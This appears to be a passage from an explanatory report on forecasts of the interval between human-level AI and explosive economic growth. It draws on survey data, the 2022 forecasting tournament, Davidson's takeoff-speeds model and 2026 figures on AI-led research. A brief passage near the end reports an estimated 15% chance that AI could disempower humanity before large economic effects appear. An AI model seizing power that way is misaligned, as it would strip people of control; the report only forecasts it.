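- The chance that dramatically faster progress has followed rises in a straight line from zero to 20% over the first two years after HLMI, and then to 80% at 30 years. It stays at 80% after that.
- The length of this delay doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives.

For each possible year of HLMI, one multiplies the chance that it arrives then by the chance that faster progress follows before 2060, and adds up the results:

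P(faster progress by 2060) = Σ P(HLMI in year *t*) × P(delay is at most 2060 − *t* years)

| HLMI arrives | Chance | Average chance that faster progress follows by 2060 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2036 | 20% | 77% | 15.5% |
| 2036–2060 | 30% | 41% | 12.2% |
| Total | 50% | | about 28% |

So even odds of HLMI by 2060 become a little better than one in four for dramatically faster progress. Doing the same for the other dates, with Karnofsky's 70% for HLMI by 2100, gives:

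| | HLMI | Dramatically faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 20% | 6% |
| By 2060 | 50% | 28% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 51% |

The second milestone reaches even odds in about 2097, some 37 years after the first, although the delay between the two events has an even chance of being over within 16 years. These figures are consistent because, in this calculation, one-fifth of the worlds with HLMI never get the speed-up, and because the probability of HLMI rises slowly after 2060.

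The two-year answer affects the result less than the 30-year answer does. Lowering the two-year answer from 20% to 5% reduces the figure for 2060 to 25%, and raising it to 50% increases the figure to 33%. Lowering the 30-year answer from 80% to 50% reduces the figure to 19%.

Independence is probably the weakest assumption. If HLMI arrives early because AI research turns out to be easy, the next advances may come quickly too, and the true figure for 2060 would be higher than 28%. The calculation also combines a forecast averaged over all respondents with the median answers of a smaller group, so it doesn't describe any one person's beliefs. Finally, it assumes, as the survey did, that science continues undisturbed.

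### AGI and growth in the 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were much more skeptical. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, 169 people spent four months in 2022 making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Eighty were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-run questions, and 89 were experts. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

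The tournament avoided defining AGI by asking when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. The median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. The tournament also asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year by 2100. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.75% chance.

Growth of 15% is a lower threshold than Davidson's 30% or Cotra's 20–30%, so these superforecasters must have thought explosive growth even less likely. If only AI could cause 15% growth, dividing their 2.75% chance of it by their 74.8% chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 suggests about a 4% chance of such growth by then if he does. Some of that AGI would arrive too late to affect the economy this century. But even if Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050, leaving 50 years for growth, the chance is at most about 13% (2.75% divided by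 20.5%).

After the tournament, the institute sent participants a second survey with different definitions. AGI meant that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labor, or that AI had caused a comparably profound transformation, and TAI meant growth above 15%. The table uses the medians, and the rows in italics show one median divided by the other.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
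| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% |
| *Growth as a share of AGI* | *4%* | *22%* |
| Second survey: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| Second survey: TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |
| *TAI as a share of AGI* | *29%* | *64%* |

These shares are rough, because the ratio of two medians needn't match the ratio a typical person would give, and slightly different groups answered each question. But the shares differ enough to be informative. The experts' 64% is close to Davidson's 60% chance that a virtual worker would lead to explosive growth, though their growth threshold was half his. The superforecasters' 4% would mean that AGI is very unlikely to lead to rapid growth.

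Much of the variation comes from differing definitions of "AGI". In the second survey, the median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, less than the 20.5% chance superforecasters had given that Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2050. They evidently thought he might do so long before cheap machines could replace workers. The stricter definition also counts an economic transformation as one way to qualify as AGI, so the definition itself brings AGI and growth closer together, regardless of the forecasts.

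Answers to the second survey were also inconsistent. It included two questions about growth above 15%, one that called it "transformative AI" and set a deadline of 2070, and one that omitted the name and set a deadline of 2100. The event should be at least as likely by the later date, yet superforecasters gave 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, experts gave 16% and 10%, and AI specialists gave 15% and 5%. Calling the event transformative AI seems to have made it more believable than describing it as a growth statistic. If so, forecasts of transformative AI and of explosive growth could differ even where the events are identical.

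### Affordable computation and growth

The tournament also tests Cotra's proxy. Superforecasters forecast the price of computation, spending on training runs and the pace of algorithmic improvement. Hadshar entered their forecasts into Cotra's model but kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation TAI requires. The resulting chance that someone could afford that much computation was about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 61% by 2100. Cotra's inputs had given about 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

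If affordable computation always led to TAI, and TAI always led to growth above 15%, superforecasters should have given such growth at least a 61% chance by 2100. They gave it less than one-twentieth of that. They must have rejected at least one assumption behind the 61% figure, but their answers don't show which. They may have thought that TAI needs more computation than Cotra estimated, since nobody asked them to accept her estimate. Or they may have thought that developers could afford the computation without managing to build TAI, or could build TAI without growth exceeding 15%.

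None of this shows that the superforecasters are right. Their track record is on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record on questions about 2100. They were also familiar with Open Philanthropy's work. One team's summary of its discussions quotes the probabilities in Karnofsky's table and calls them "very thoughtful numbers", and another passage mentions that Cotra had recently shortened her timelines. The participants considered the case for short timelines and still gave very fast growth a low probability.

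By contrast, Grilo and Holm reported that on 25 June 2022 the community prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus was a gap of one month between AGI and a year in which world output rose 25% above every previous year. They took this as support for Cotra's definition of TAI, though they worried that causation might run the other way. Because growth is measured over a year, a one-month gap effectively treats AGI and explosive growth as one event. An estimate of time is also a poor way to express the possibility that the superforecasters took most seriously, which is that AGI arrives but such growth never does.

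### Davidson's modelled interval

The surveys measure opinions about the gap but don't explain it. In 2023 Davidson tried to model the gap in his *Takeoff speeds report*, which extends the biological anchors method from estimating the date of one milestone to estimating the time between several. "Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it.

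In this report, unlike in 2021, Davidson adjusts Cotra's forecast for the difference between TAI and AGI. Because AGI is plausibly harder to develop, he raises her median requirement tenfold, from 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ FLOP. He doesn't derive the factor of ten, but readers can use it to convert a forecast of one milestone into a forecast of the other. If the effective computation in the largest training run (raw computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows fivefold a year, it takes about 17 months to grow tenfold. If the factor of ten is about right, the gap between TAI and AGI is therefore small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast. If AGI required a thousand times as much computation as TAI, the gap would be more than four years.

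Davidson's main interval runs from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they do so. For such an interval,

time between milestones = ln(*R*) / *g*

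where *R* is how many times more effective computation the later milestone needs, and *g* is the continuous growth rate of effective computation. Davidson's simplest example has spending growing at 30%, computation per dollar at 40% and algorithms at 40%, so *g* is 1.1. A millionfold difference then takes about 13 years.

His best guess for the difference between 20% and 100% of tasks is much smaller, a factor of 10,000. At the same steady pace, that would take a little over eight years. But he expects the pace to increase, because investors would spend far more once AI could do 20% of all cognitive work, and because AI would help with research. He estimates that progress would be about 1.3 times as fast with 20% of AI research tasks automated, and about 1.8 times as fast with 40%. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortens the interval by a factor of about 2.5.

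In a post on this work for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gives probabilities for the length of the interval, on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks in the world economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| The same, if AGI needs only about 10³¹ FLOP | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Tasks in AI research | 10% | 30% | 70% |

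The interval for AI research is longer because it starts sooner. Davidson expects AI to be able to do 20% of AI research well before it can do 20% of the economy's cognitive work. By the time AI reaches the later milestone, it would already be speeding up its own development.

The factor of 10,000 is the main point of dispute. Davidson ranks it second only to the total requirement for AGI among quantities that are both very important and very uncertain. A comparison with animals suggests a smaller factor. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do 20% of human jobs no matter how much training they got. By his estimate, tripling a model's size would take only about ten times as much training computation. The factor could also be smaller because partly automating a job can be nearly as hard as automating all of it, since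 companies organize work around one person who knows the whole context.

However, the comparison with animals treats ability as a single scale. AI already beats people at tasks that depend on memory, speed or large amounts of practice, and it may automate many of these while remaining poor at others. Davidson points out that people have arguably automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that brought them no closer to automating everything. If AI automates today's tasks in the same way, it could automate the first 20% decades before the last.

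### From what AI can do to what it does

Davidson's Open Philanthropy post distinguishes AI's capabilities from its effect on the world. He expects about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. But he expects about ten years between businesses using AI for 20% of economic tasks and using it for more than 95%, assuming that people keep control of it. He expects this to take longer because adoption is usually slow, people facing replacement will resist, and people will be cautious about handing over important decisions. He isn't confident in this, because very capable AI might help its users overcome these barriers, or developers might keep their best systems for their own research and then release them all at once.

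Scott Alexander estimates a similar delay in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Once such AI exists, he gives a 25% chance that it does at least half of those jobs within three years and a 50% chance within ten. If the delay doesn't depend on the date, his numbers imply at least a 25% chance that AI does half of all knowledge work by 2044. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and that AI has so far spread faster.

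Output may lag even after AI is adopted. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited thinking would raise GDP only about fourfold if the amount of machines and buildings and the level of technology stayed the same, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials for a house. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore includes a separate measure of impact, the time yearly growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Davidson trusts his forecasts of capability more than his forecasts of growth, which leave out several possible delays. He also warns that economic signs of dangerous AI may not appear until long after the AI does.

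He also gives about a 15% chance that AI could disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy, the value of only about 6% of cognitive tasks. In that case, it would be a serious mistake to conclude from the absence of fast growth that advanced AI was still far off.

### Research automation and world output in 2026

By 2026, AI companies had begun to publish their own measurements of how much research AI does. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. The same month, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

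Anthropic's 26% is not directly comparable to the percentages in Davidson's table, where it would fall just after the start of the interval for AI research. Davidson counts a task as automated only when AI could replace everyone who does it, while Claude leads its share of the work under human supervision. Anthropic's figure also covers only one company, which used its own models to make the ratings. At most, it suggests that the share of research AI can take on may rise very quickly.

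A rising share doesn't guarantee a feedback loop either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. In the model, AI has to become able to do more of the research, and it also has to get more done with the same computation on the tasks it already does. Fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli finds that the first kind of improvement is probably fast enough and that the second is borderline. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about the second kind of improvement is the largest reason that the figure isn't closer to 0% or 100%. Anthropic's index concerns the first kind, so it could keep rising without showing whether progress will keep accelerating.

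World output shows nothing comparable. It has grown about 3% a year in recent decades and, by Davidson's figures, last grew more than 5% in 2006. He would exclude a rebound from a war or a disaster. Statisticians won't have a figure for the whole of 2026 until next year, but another year near 3% would be consistent with nearly every estimate of the gap, because AI research is such a small part of the economy. When Davidson wrote, the world spent about $20 billion a year on research into AI software, or 0.02% of its output. Doubling the productivity of that research, or even of research ten times as large, would not visibly change GDP until the resulting AI did other work.

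Much broader automation might also be hard to see at first. Davidson estimates that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of world output. If businesses adopted it evenly over a decade, growth would rise from 3% to about 4%, still below the 5% at which he starts measuring an economic takeoff.

He also expected use to follow ability most closely in AI research, because regulation is lighter there and developers have strong reasons to use their own systems. Rapid adoption inside AI companies is therefore little evidence of how quickly hospitals, building sites or governments will adopt AI. Nobody can measure the gap between full automation of research and explosive growth until AI has taken over the research, and the systems OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026 still worked under human direction.
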